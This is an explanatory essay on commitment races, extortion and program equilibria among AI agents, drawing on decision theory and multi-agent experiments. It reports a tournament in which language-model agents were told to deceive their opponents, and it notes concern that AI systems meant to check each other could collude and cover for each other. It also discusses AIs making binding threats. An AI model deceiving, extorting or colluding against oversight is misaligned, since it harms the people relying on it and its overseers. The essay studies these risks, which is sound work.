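Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 60 instead of 50 by locking in. There are two equilibria in which one agent locks in and the other waits, but nothing in the game determines which agent gets which role. In the only equilibrium that treats the agents alike, each locks in with a probability *p* that makes both choices equally good for the other:

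60(1 − *p*) = 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.2. Both agents lock in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and each averages 48.

The risk rises quickly with the size of the demand. For a demand *d* above 50, the same calculation gives *p* = (*d* − 50)/50:

| Demand | Each locks in | Both lock in | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
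| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

The agents commit less often when conflict is more damaging. If each lost 50 when both demanded 60, each would commit to that demand only 10% of the time, and conflict would occur 1% of the time.

These figures assume that each agent correctly estimates how likely the other is to lock in. In the original game, locking in is the better choice whenever that probability is below 20%. If both agents think it is 10%, both lock in and conflict is certain. Each chose reasonably given its beliefs, so calculating payoffs more skillfully would not have helped.

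### Locking in before the other side can check

The *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes how this could happen between AI systems. An AI might commit itself by handing a negotiation to a successor that has to follow instructions others can audit. Suppose two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may bind their successors before either sees the other's commitment.

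The longer it takes to verify a commitment, the more likely both agents are to commit to incompatible demands. Suppose each agent becomes ready to commit at a random moment within the same hour, and immediately commits to demanding 60 unless it has already verified the other's demand. With instant verification, the earlier agent gets 60 and the later one 40. With a delay of 6 minutes, both demand 60 and get nothing if they become ready within 6 minutes of each other, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. With a delay of 30 minutes, this happens 75% of the time, and each agent averages 12.5 instead of 50.

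Since a commitment that nobody can verify gains nothing, the race arises when agents expect others to verify their commitments eventually, but not immediately.

One apparent solution is a revocable commitment, such as "demand 60 unless the other side has locked in an incompatible demand". The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AIs might reject this, because an opponent that can read the exception will exploit it. In the example, such an opponent locks in 60 and the agent gets 40, the same as if it had waited. Kokotajlo sees a similar problem with longer lists of exceptions. While deciding which exceptions to include, an agent may realise that a certain opponent will threaten it whatever it does, and adding an exception for that opponent would mean giving in.

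### Two definitions of bullying

Commitments meant to prevent extortion can also conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

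These definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of computing power, of which A can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is 33.3 for A and 66.7 for B. If A has adopted the Nash solution and B the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A demands 50 and B demands 66.7. Each sees the other's demand as bullying and punishes it, though both asked only for what they considered fair. If each had adopted the other's definition, they would have asked for 83.3 in total and had no reason to fight.

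The two AIs can't correct the mistake when they meet years later, because they have already made binding commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk is interested in safe Pareto improvements partly because they can make such a conflict less harmful without requiring the two sides to agree on what is fair.

### Would capable agents race?

Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI, unlike a person, could acquire a lifelong commitment through a change to its code, and that others could more easily believe that commitment. Some AIs might also be hard to retaliate against, or have little reputation to lose. People do make brutal threats where no authority restrains them.

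Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, replied that races occur only between agents that act like "idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed. If he thinks 50 is fair and someone demands 60, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side then gets slightly less than 50 on average, however early it committed.

This policy removes the incentive to race if the other side knows about it before committing and then chooses the response that gets it the most. A demander that has already committed to 60 without reading the policy can't respond to it. Against that demander, Yudkowsky's agent averages about 33, whereas accepting would have given it 40. Others in the discussion objected that the demander could likewise decide that 60 is its fair share and punish anyone with a different standard, hoping they will adapt. Yudkowsky expects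 sufficiently capable agents to avoid such contests, but this requires them to settle on compatible ideas of fairness before they can compare those ideas.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 but did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory, even informally. Dai suggested that perhaps everyone will try to win the race as cleverly as possible, or will mix racing with trading. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) also lists commitment races among the field's open problems. Dai's doubt applies even if two agents can read each other perfectly, because each still has to decide how much to think before it commits. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he did not know how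 to resolve, and said he had only described properties that a solution should have.

Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these situations well, but he was concerned about the AIs that people will actually build. Under standard accounts of rationality, an agent should pick its best reply to what others do, and a developer might build an AI that way. An AI might also pick up this habit early and be caught in a race to commit first before it can redesign itself.

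He suggested defences such as a classifier that checks each planned action for signs that someone is exploiting the agent. An opponent that can simulate the agent might find a form of exploitation that the classifier misses, just as the Go adversaries found positions that KataGo misjudged. An agent could also avoid thinking about what hostile agents might demand until it has adopted a sound bargaining policy. Kokotajlo concedes that refusing every threat doesn't protect an agent from an opponent that has already committed. But he thinks the incentive to race weakens as more agents resist, and he expects AIs to manage such conflicts better than people do.

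The discussion so far rests on thought experiments rather than tests of AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, even when they have the time and tools to do so.

### Choosing a demand before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be under little time pressure. An agent needs to commit before it reads the other's commitment and before its own reasoning takes too much compute for the other to simulate. Until then, it can keep thinking. Each side can therefore work out a moderate demand, commit to it, and only then simulate the other.

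If the demands overlap slightly, a suitable rule can keep the damage small. The essay imagines two agents that each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The pie shrinks in steps:

1. Each agent takes 50% and loses 1 point, which leaves 49%.
2. Each is now 2 points short of its demand, so each destroys another point of the other's share, leaving 48%.
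3. The shortfall has grown to 3 points, so each destroys another half point, and so on until both have 47%.

The extra punishment discourages greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% at no risk to itself, since it would keep 49% if the other resisted and get 70% if the other asked for only 30%. But the damage grows quickly as the demands overlap more. If both agents demanded 60%, the same rule would leave each with 20%.

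The proposal assumes that neither side can read the other before committing, and that both can verify commitments afterwards. The essay's author soon doubted the first assumption, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately, and put the chance that the solution works at 75%. Three days later the author found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception for opponents that had irrevocably committed to an ultimatum before they could know about the exception. Yielding to these opponents avoids a fight without encouraging imitators, because the exception excludes anyone who knew of it. But if agents reason this way, an opponent can win by rushing into an ultimatum without thinking, so both sides again race to commit first. The author still thought the punishment rule might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

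Refusing to look also affects the other side. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold, which would make it pointless for the other driver to throw out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that this resembles a commitment. The other driver can still see the blindfold and may swerve because of it.

### Revising a commitment made in ignorance

An agent that commits early may have overlooked something important. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way for it to change its mind without giving in to whatever it learns. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best according to its initial beliefs, even if it later learns that doing so will leave it worse off. An open-minded one also revises those initial beliefs when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, and then follows the policy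 that is best according to the revised beliefs.

One example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor moves first, but it foresees how Alice will respond and picks its best reply to her policy, so Alice is effectively the leader. If her policy is to dare whatever the predictor does, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, it dares and she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10.

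Alice plans always to dare. Then the predictor dares, and she realizes she may be facing a "crazy" predictor that dares no matter what. Suppose she should have given this possibility a probability of *c* from the start. Then the expected value of always daring was −10*c*, and that of swerving in response to a dare was −1, so swerving is better if *c* is above 10%. If *c* is 20%, a closed-minded Alice, who sticks to her plan, averages −2, while an open-minded Alice, who swerves, gets −1.

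A normal predictor can exploit her open-mindedness. It foresees that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that refuses to revise its policy when doing so would make it exploitable, but in this game that version always dares and averages −2. They show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and choose the best policy by its revised beliefs, and they prefer the exploitable version.

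In their example, the predictor knows Alice's policy perfectly, while Alice can't tell which predictor she faces. If neither side can read the other in time, open-mindedness helps with possibilities an agent has overlooked, but not with risks it has knowingly taken. Two agents that have considered everything and still expect each other to back down will both demand 60.

### Whether AI systems could verify commitments

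*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* questions whether AIs could easily read each other. Systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to each other as human brains, and more varied. Advanced AIs might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read, so they could gain the ability to make credible commitments later than other abilities. Even then, an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before making itself transparent, and verifying that it had not would take considerable resources.

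The essay suggests that agents could jointly build a far more capable arbiter to verify their commitments, or rely on chains of trust. If A and B can verify each other, and so can B and C, then A and C can deal through B, but each extra link would probably add to the delay. An arbiter could prevent collisions by comparing both demands before either became binding, but only if neither agent could lock in a demand elsewhere first.

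## Whether mutual transparency helps targets or extortionists more

A target that can read the threatener's program can tell a binding threat from a bluff and decide in advance which programs to pay and which to refuse. Two DupocBots cooperate because each can read the other. In a threat game, mutual transparency likewise makes peace possible, but it also makes extortion possible.

### Two program equilibria

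Suppose both players in the running example submit programs, and each program can read the other. The target's program pays or refuses. The threatener's program then either does 10 of harm, at a cost of 2 to itself, or leaves the target alone. Here are two program equilibria:

| | Threatener's program | Target's program | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Do the harm unless the target pays at least 6 | Pay 6 if the other program does the harm for any smaller payment but not for 6; otherwise pay nothing | 6 | −6 |
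| Peace | Never do the harm | Never pay | 0 | 0 |

In the extortion equilibrium, a target that switched to paying less would suffer the harm and end up with −10 or worse. The threatener can't gain by demanding 9 instead, because this target pays nothing to a program that demands 9, and the threatener would end up with −2. In the peaceful equilibrium, the target already has the most it can get, and the threatener can't do better than 0 because no program could get money out of the target.

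By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, any payment from 0 to 10 can be an equilibrium, not just 6. The threatener's minimax value is 0, because it can always secure 0 by never doing the harm, and a target that never pays can hold it to 0. The target's minimax value is −10, because it can always limit its loss to 10 by not paying, and a threatener that always does the harm can hold it to that. Replacing each 6 in the extortion programs with the chosen amount gives the corresponding equilibrium.

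The theorem allows wasteful equilibria. If the target pays 4 and the threatener still does the harm half the time, the threatener averages 3 and the target −9. Both payoffs are above the players' minimax values, so a suitable pair of programs can produce this outcome with neither side gaining by switching to another program.

Without binding commitments, the running example had only one outcome, in which the target keeps its money and suffers no harm. Mutual transparency adds all the others but does not determine which one occurs. The players may also aim for different outcomes. As the Effective Altruism Foundation points out, a threatener following the extortion equilibrium may meet a target following the peaceful one, in which case the threatener gets −2 and the target −10.

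### Extortionists and conditional cooperators

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Critch's payoffs, any player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting, and each player also gets 1 if neither can read the other. So no program equilibrium leaves a player worse off than it would be without transparency, but the gains can be very unequal. In one equilibrium, player 1 cooperates half the time and player 2 always cooperates, which gives player 1 an average of 2.5 and player 2 only 1.

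The target in the running example can guarantee itself only −10, but it gets 0 if nobody can make binding commitments. An extortionist can take that difference. A conditional cooperator has to leave its partner at least as well off as it would be with no deal, while an extortionist only has to leave its target no worse off than it would be if harmed.

| Who can bind themselves to a program that the other side can read | Target gets |
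|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Only the threatener | Almost −10 |
| Only the target | 0 |
| Both | Anything from −10 to 0 |

If the extortionist could make binding threats even without mutual transparency, transparency can therefore only help the target, and otherwise it can only hurt.

A threatener may also gain from being able to prove that it will keep a promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. Suppose a company values its files at 10 but thinks it has only a 60% chance of getting them back if it pays, so it will pay at most 6. If the attacker's program can prove that it will restore the files, the company will pay up to 10, so the program's trustworthiness lets the attacker demand a larger ransom.

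### What simulation adds

In their 2023 paper on simulation, Kovařík and colleagues call a game a generalised trust game if both players would gain from letting the simulated player make a binding commitment. In almost every such game, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both. Cheaper simulation also makes the simulated player more honest. In the example of Alice and the AI assistant, the company cheats 7% of the time when a simulation costs Alice $7,000, but would cheat only 1% of the time at $1,000. Alice would simulate equally often in both cases.

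In a threat game, simulation favours the player being simulated. If an outside party pays the threatener to simulate the target, the threatener always does so. The target can then refuse, knowing that the threatener will see this and leave it alone, so the only remaining equilibrium is peaceful. If the outside party instead pays the target to simulate the threatener, the only remaining equilibrium is extortion, because the threatener knows that the target will see its commitment and give in.

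That protection for the target is fragile. Kovařík and colleagues proved that any equilibrium without random choices remains an equilibrium when the simulating player has to pay for the simulation. In the running example, if every target pays, a threatener learns nothing useful by reading the target, so it threatens without reading. And if threateners don't read, a target that refuses loses 10 instead of the 6 it would lose by paying. Extortion can therefore continue even when reading costs almost nothing.

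Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the player who simulates always picks its best reply to what it sees, and they acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. The assumption excludes a threatener that reads the target, finds that it will refuse, and carries out the threat anyway because it has committed to doing so.

Simulation can also destroy cooperation between honest partners. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One then puts their share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If the other partner guesses the password, that partner gets 200 in total and the owner is left with −10, but a wrong guess means jail, which counts as −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, nobody would risk a guess. But a partner who could easily simulate the owner's choice of password would steal the money, so the owner would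 refuse to start the business and each would miss out on the 100.

Conditional cooperators also need more precise information than extortionists. As described earlier, Alice can't profitably check a robot if she sees only its probability of cheating, because the owner lets it cheat as often as she will tolerate. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) found that she can profit if she has a cautious alternative. Suppose full trust earns her 20 if the robot is honest and loses her 100 if it cheats, while partial trust earns her 10 or loses her 25. She then prefers full trust only if the robot is honest at least 88% of the time. The owner wants her full trust, so he usually makes the robot that honest. Alice then gains about 5.9 on average, which more than covers a checking cost of 2. A threatener needs no such alternative, since a binding threat can be profitable even if the target will probably refuse.

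A designer can't expect a simple rule for whether simulation will help in a new game. Kovařík and colleagues proved that deciding whether simulation creates an equilibrium better for both players is NP-hard in general when it reveals only probabilities.

### Punishing threateners

Targets might make extortion less attractive by punishing it. Suppose the target can give up 1 to reduce the threatener's payoff by 8. If the target refuses to pay, suffers the harm and then punishes the threatener, it ends up with −11 instead of −10, and the threatener ends up with −10 instead of −2.

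First take threateners that can't tell targets apart. If a share *r* of targets refuses, a threatener expects

6(1 − *r*) − 2*r* = 6 − 8*r*

which falls to zero when 75% of targets refuse. If those who refuse also punish, it expects

6(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 6 − 16*r*

which falls to zero at 37.5%. Punishment thus halves the share of refusers needed to stop extortion. But each refuser would rather leave the punishing to others, because punishing costs 1 and doesn't undo the harm.

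If threateners can read each target, they can single out those who pay. This table shows what happens to 100 targets when nobody punishes:

| Number who refuse | Can threateners tell them apart? | Threateners' total gain | Each payer gets | Each refuser gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 200 | −6 | −10 |
| 50 | Yes | 300 | −6 | 0 |
| 80 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | Yes | 120 | −6 | 0 |

Targets who refuse to pay protect those who would pay only if threateners can't tell them apart. If 80 of 100 targets refuse, threatening all of them is unprofitable, so the other 20 are safe too. A threatener who can read the targets can threaten only those 20. This remains true when refusers also punish threateners. If 40 targets refuse and punish while 60 pay, a threatener who can't tell them apart would lose 40 overall by threatening everyone. One who can read them threatens only the payers, collects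 360, and avoids punishment.

Being readable helps targets that refuse and hurts those that pay. A target that can choose its own program must also allow for threateners that don't read it. If it refuses, it loses 10 to each of these and nothing to a threatener that reads first and is free to walk away. If it pays, it loses 6 to a threatener of either kind. Refusing is therefore better if more than 40% of threateners read first. The threshold is about 45% for a target that also punishes.

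Above that level, targets that can rewrite their programs have a reason to switch to refusing, and extortion becomes less profitable as they do. Any targets that can't switch remain exposed. For example, a hospital that can't treat patients without its files may be unable to convince anyone that it would refuse.

Punishing a threatener is most useful when it has some information about its target but is not certain what the target will do. Without punishment, a threat is profitable if the chance of payment is above 25%, and punishment raises that threshold to 62.5%. A threatener with a poor reconstruction of the target's program might make the threat at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

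### When punishment fails

Punishment can't deter a threatener whose program is already fixed. Once the program demands 6, a target that refuses and also punishes loses 11 instead of 10. The punishment may still influence the next program that the threatener's owner writes, or other threateners who find out about it. If nobody learns of it and the program never changes, the target loses the extra 1 without deterring anyone.

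A threatener can also hide its threat from everyone except the target. Its program might behave peacefully towards every other opponent, so outsiders who test it against them find nothing to punish. The target must be able to verify the threat but may be unable to prove it to others.

Duclaux and colleagues proved a general limit on what programs can reward or punish. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that takes any other action but that the opponent can't distinguish from the original. Then the equilibria without random choices have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game without programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect.

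Their theorem also applies to a version of the running example in which payment and harm happen at the same moment. The only outcome is then no payment and no harm, so secrecy that prevents conditional cooperation also prevents extortion. In practice, however, a threatener can usually wait to see whether the target pays. It then doesn't need to read the target's program, as long as the target believes the threatener's program.

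A target may wrongly punish an honest agent. Suppose it meets 1,000 agents, of which 10 are threateners, and punishes every agent whose program seems to contain a threat. If it recognises all the threateners but mistakes 2% of the honest agents for threateners, it punishes about 20 honest agents and 10 threateners. At an error rate of 12%, roughly that of o4-mini on the original code in the SPARC benchmark, it would punish about 120 honest agents.

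Each honest agent would then expect to lose 0.12 × 8 = 0.96 per meeting, so it would avoid any deal worth less than that. Some might retaliate, as in Kokotajlo's example of two AIs with different definitions of bullying. A target can reduce these mistakes by waiting until an agent makes a demand or does harm, but then it can't prevent the first attack.

### Experiments with programs that read each other

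*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts that in a 2013 tournament of the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma, analysing other programs was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, replaced handwritten programs with agents that learn. Each agent predicted the other's move and responded to the prediction, with at least a 0.1% chance of acting without looking so that the predictions would end. Simple learners, which treated the opponent's behaviour as fixed, always ended up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Learners that took into account how their own changes would affect the opponent's learning did much better. At the best setting, when they looked about three of the opponent's learning steps ahead,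 they almost always cooperated. (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner summarise this work as showing that transparent learners do not reach cooperative equilibria, which doesn't match Hutter's result for the Prisoner's Dilemma.)

In Chicken, by contrast, agents that looked three steps ahead exploited those that looked fewer or more steps ahead. Each agent got 30 if both swerved and −30 if both went straight. If only one swerved, it got 0 and the other got 40. The three-step agents averaged 33.0 against agents that looked one step ahead, which got 9.8, and 39.4 against agents that looked ten steps ahead, which got 1.0. When two three-step agents met, each averaged about 21, hardly more than the 20 they would have averaged between them if one had always swerved for the other.

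Some agents in Hutter's experiments learned to stop responding to predictions and go straight, the equivalent of throwing out the steering wheel. With a cruder version of the learning method and a long look-ahead, both agents went straight because each expected the other to give way, and they got the worst possible outcome.

Chicken is closer to extortion than the Prisoner's Dilemma because an agent that goes straight risks a large loss to make its opponent yield. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that the cooperation seen in the Prisoner's Dilemma would carry over to threats. But the learning agents had only a few parameters each, and the work is six years old.

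Hutter also found a hint of how an agent might learn to resist bad offers. In a simplified Ultimatum Game, one player could offer the other $5 or $2 out of $10. A simple learner always became more willing to accept $2, but a learner that anticipated the proposer's learning sometimes became less willing, because refusing would push the proposer towards offering $5. The players could not predict each other's moves, so the result concerns learning rather than transparency.

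### Tournaments with deceptive agents

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models would use readable code to cooperate or to deceive. They gave each copy of the model Kimi K2 one of three objectives: to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to mislead its opponent whenever that helped. In each of ten rounds, both agents in a pair wrote a Python program that could read the opponent's current program, and the two programs played ten turns of a game. The agents then saw each other's code and could rewrite their own. The researchers repeated each match-up ten times.

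The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents in either game. All three types scored best against cooperative agents, who lost only a few points to the others. According to GPT-4o's classification of the strategies, cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures against what their opponent had done before. Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.

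The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first round. But the agents kept adapting between rounds, and GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of later strategies to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Access to old code and results therefore seems to have mattered more than reading the current program during play, much as in the 2013 tournament.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Deception can persist once it is common, even though a deceptive agent gains little in a typical match. The scores come from ten runs per pairing with a single model, so small differences in them could change which populations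 are stable.

### More transparency, more cooperation

The most recent evidence is a model of partial transparency that Duclaux and colleagues published in November 2026. They used eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including DupocBot and CupodBot, and varied how much information each program had about its opponent's identity. Transparency ranges from 0, where a program has no such information, to 1, where it has the opponent's exact identity. Each program also has a level of caution, and it cooperates only if it assigns at least that probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with.

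Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. For programs that received information about their opponent's behaviour, with caution set to 80%, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 50%, the threshold was 0.14 for these programs and 0.07 for programs that received information about the structure of their opponent's code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

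Partial information also removes some of DupocBot's protection. The version of DupocBot for this model may cooperate because its opponent is probably a cooperator, even when the opponent is actually a defector.

The sharp threshold depends partly on assumed outcomes for DupocBot's games against two of the other programs, which rest on the open problem about proof length mentioned earlier. If the assumed outcomes are wrong, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but no longer through a single threshold. The results also depend on which programs are available, though Duclaux and colleagues found the same three kinds of equilibria under full transparency in all four sets of programs they tried.

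Duclaux and colleagues worry about this cooperation among AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. Two such systems could cover for each other at the expense of the people relying on them, and more transparency between the systems would then make oversight less effective.

### The missing experiments on threats

None of these experiments lets an agent commit to harming another at its own expense to enforce a demand. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and taking an opponent's coin both benefit the agent that does them, so neither needs a commitment. Going straight in Chicken comes closer to such a threat, but the agents there can't make demands of different sizes or punish a threat afterwards. The results therefore show mainly that transparency can help agents that want to avoid defection, and they provide little evidence on whether it would help agents resist extortion.

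*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) is an exception to the focus on defection, because its language models decide whether to give in to threats. One of its prompts tells the agent always to give in to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones, such as a protester's threat to stop watering their own houseplants. Anyone who could read that prompt would know to make a threat severe and credible.

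## Building an agent that refuses threats

The simplest defence against threats is a rule never to give in, published where any threatener can read it. A threatener who reads the rule before committing has no reason to make the threat, as earlier examples showed. It is harder to explain why the agent should keep to the rule if a threat arrives anyway, and harder still to write code that recognises a threat.

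### The argument for refusing

Philosophers disagree about how an agent should choose when someone has already predicted its choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent picks the action with the best effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it picks the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third theory, FDT, in which the agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. That output has effects wherever the procedure runs, including on the computer of someone predicting the agent.

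In the Mechanical Blackmail problem, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if published. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it starts. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

Suppose the program is running. A CDT or EDT agent compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer started the program because she foresaw this. An FDT agent compares what would have happened under each output of its procedure. If the output is "pay", she starts the program and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she never starts it and the agent loses nothing, so the FDT agent refuses.

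Small errors in her predictions don't change this. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. At 0.11% it would cost $1,100, and an FDT agent would pay. (The paper prints 0.011%, but this must be a slip, since the two policies cost the same at 0.1%.)

The updateless agents described earlier would also refuse, because refusing was the best policy before any threat arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that likewise chooses a policy rather than a single action.

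A predictor can also take money from an agent without threatening it. In XOR Blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these holds:

- there are no termites, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter
- there are termites, and the homeowner will not pay

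An EDT agent pays because paying would indicate that the house has no termites, even though the payment has no effect on whether it does. If the rumour has a 1% chance of being true, an agent that pays gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $990 on average, in addition to any termite damage. An agent that refuses has termites just as often and pays nothing. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an earlier version in which the victim is an AI that trades stocks and the sender is a researcher who can read its source code.

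### Two philosophers' objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal, imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, and the victim will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. The victim might have avoided blackmail by being a different sort of person, but, he writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

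One reply is that the victim might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, where refusing would prevent the real blackmail. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself. A program can't be sure of this, because a threatener might run a copy of the program on the exact message it plans to send, so that the copy and the original receive the same input. The copy's refusal can then stop the threat.

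This reply has less force if the threatener predicts the agent in some other way. MacAskill (2019) points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor might know only whether someone is English or Scottish. An FDT agent would then probably treat the prediction as merely correlated with its choice, and choose as a CDT agent does. By this reasoning, an FDT agent might pay a ransomware gang that had predicted its response only from its revenue and insurance.

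MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if she expected the agent to choose right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see a bomb in the left box, and a note from the predictor confirms she put it there. Under FDT, the agent should take the left box and burn to death, because agents who choose left almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thinks that under any acceptable theory, an agent that knows the result of each action must take the action with the better result.

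Abram Demski, another decision theorist, replied that a policy should be judged by the probabilities at the start of the problem. Choosing left kills one agent in a trillion trillion and saves each of the others $100. Under MacAskill's principle, the choice is judged only by what happens to the agent who has already seen the bomb.

Much of this dispute disappears for an agent's designer, who chooses its policy before any threat arrives. MacAskill suggests judging acts and agents separately, so that paying can be the right act even though it is better to be an agent that refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT agents would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse.

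The choice of decision theory still matters if the agent can rewrite itself. In Mechanical Blackmail, a CDT agent with an added rule against paying would save $999,000 by deleting the rule once the program was running. A blackmailer who knew this would ignore the rule. An FDT agent would have no reason to delete it. A designer therefore needs an agent that has no reason to delete the rule or one that can't change it. Even if the agent refuses, the threat in the running example is still profitable if the agent's owner pays more than 25% of the time.

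Another way to get refusal is Schwarz's proposal to build a CDT agent that is too proud to submit. Suppose the agent counts giving in as an extra loss of 5 and faces a threatened harm of 10. Paying 6 would then count as a loss of 11, so it would refuse. But it would still pay any demand below 5. To refuse every demand, it must count giving in as an extra loss at least as large as the harm, and a threatener who can read that figure can prepare a larger harm.

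### When refusal pays

In the running example, refusing was better than paying if more than 40% of threateners read the target first. Suppose 100 agents could each demand 6 and threaten a harm of 10. A target that always pays loses 600, while one that always refuses loses 10 for each agent that acts regardless of the rule, so the refuser loses less if fewer than 60 do.

In general, refusing is better if the share of threateners who act regardless is smaller than the demand divided by the harm:

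| Demand | Harm | Refusing is better if the share who act regardless is below |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 90% |
| 6 | 10 | 60% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The fourth row is Mechanical Blackmail, and the last is Schwarz's example if ruin costs $1,000,000. Even an FDT agent would pay the $1 there unless the blackmailer mistakenly threatened fewer than one in a million refusers. The case for refusing is therefore weakest when the demand is tiny and the harm is enormous.

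The calculation for 100 threateners understates how much a target that pays would lose, because it assumes that everyone demands 6. Threateners who can read the target would demand almost 10. If *n* threateners act regardless and demand 6, and the rest read the target, paying loses about 6*n* + 10(100 − *n*) and refusing loses 10*n*. Refusing is better until about 71 of the 100 act regardless.

A designer can't estimate *n* just by counting the threats that arrive. Suppose 40 threateners make threats regardless of the agent's policy and 60 walk away because it refuses. The agent's records show 40 threats and a loss of 400, and paying those 40 would have cost 240. But the records omit the 60 threats that refusal prevented. If the agent had a policy of paying, it would have faced those too, and paid at least 600 in total. An agent that retrains on its own records could therefore learn to pay.

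### Threateners who act regardless

Some threateners can't read the agent's rule. For example, self-spreading malware encrypts files without checking who owns them. The designer can make the rule clear to more careful threateners by keeping it short and proving that the agent runs it.

Other threateners committed before they learned of the target's rule of refusing threats, as *The Commitment Races problem* describes. A threatener might do this deliberately because it expects targets to adopt such rules. Even the ability to read each other's decision procedures perfectly doesn't determine which agent gives way. The extortion and peace equilibria showed this, and the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* also argues it.

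A threatener can use the updateless argument too. If 70% of targets would pay a threatener who always follows through, that policy earns 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 2 = 3.6 per target. An updateless threatener would therefore carry out its threat even after learning that a particular target refuses. But the essay suggests that an updateless agent might give up extortion if it expects similar agents to reason as it does. Before learning its role, it was as likely to be a target as a threatener, so payments of 6 would cancel out on average, and every threat carried out would destroy 12.

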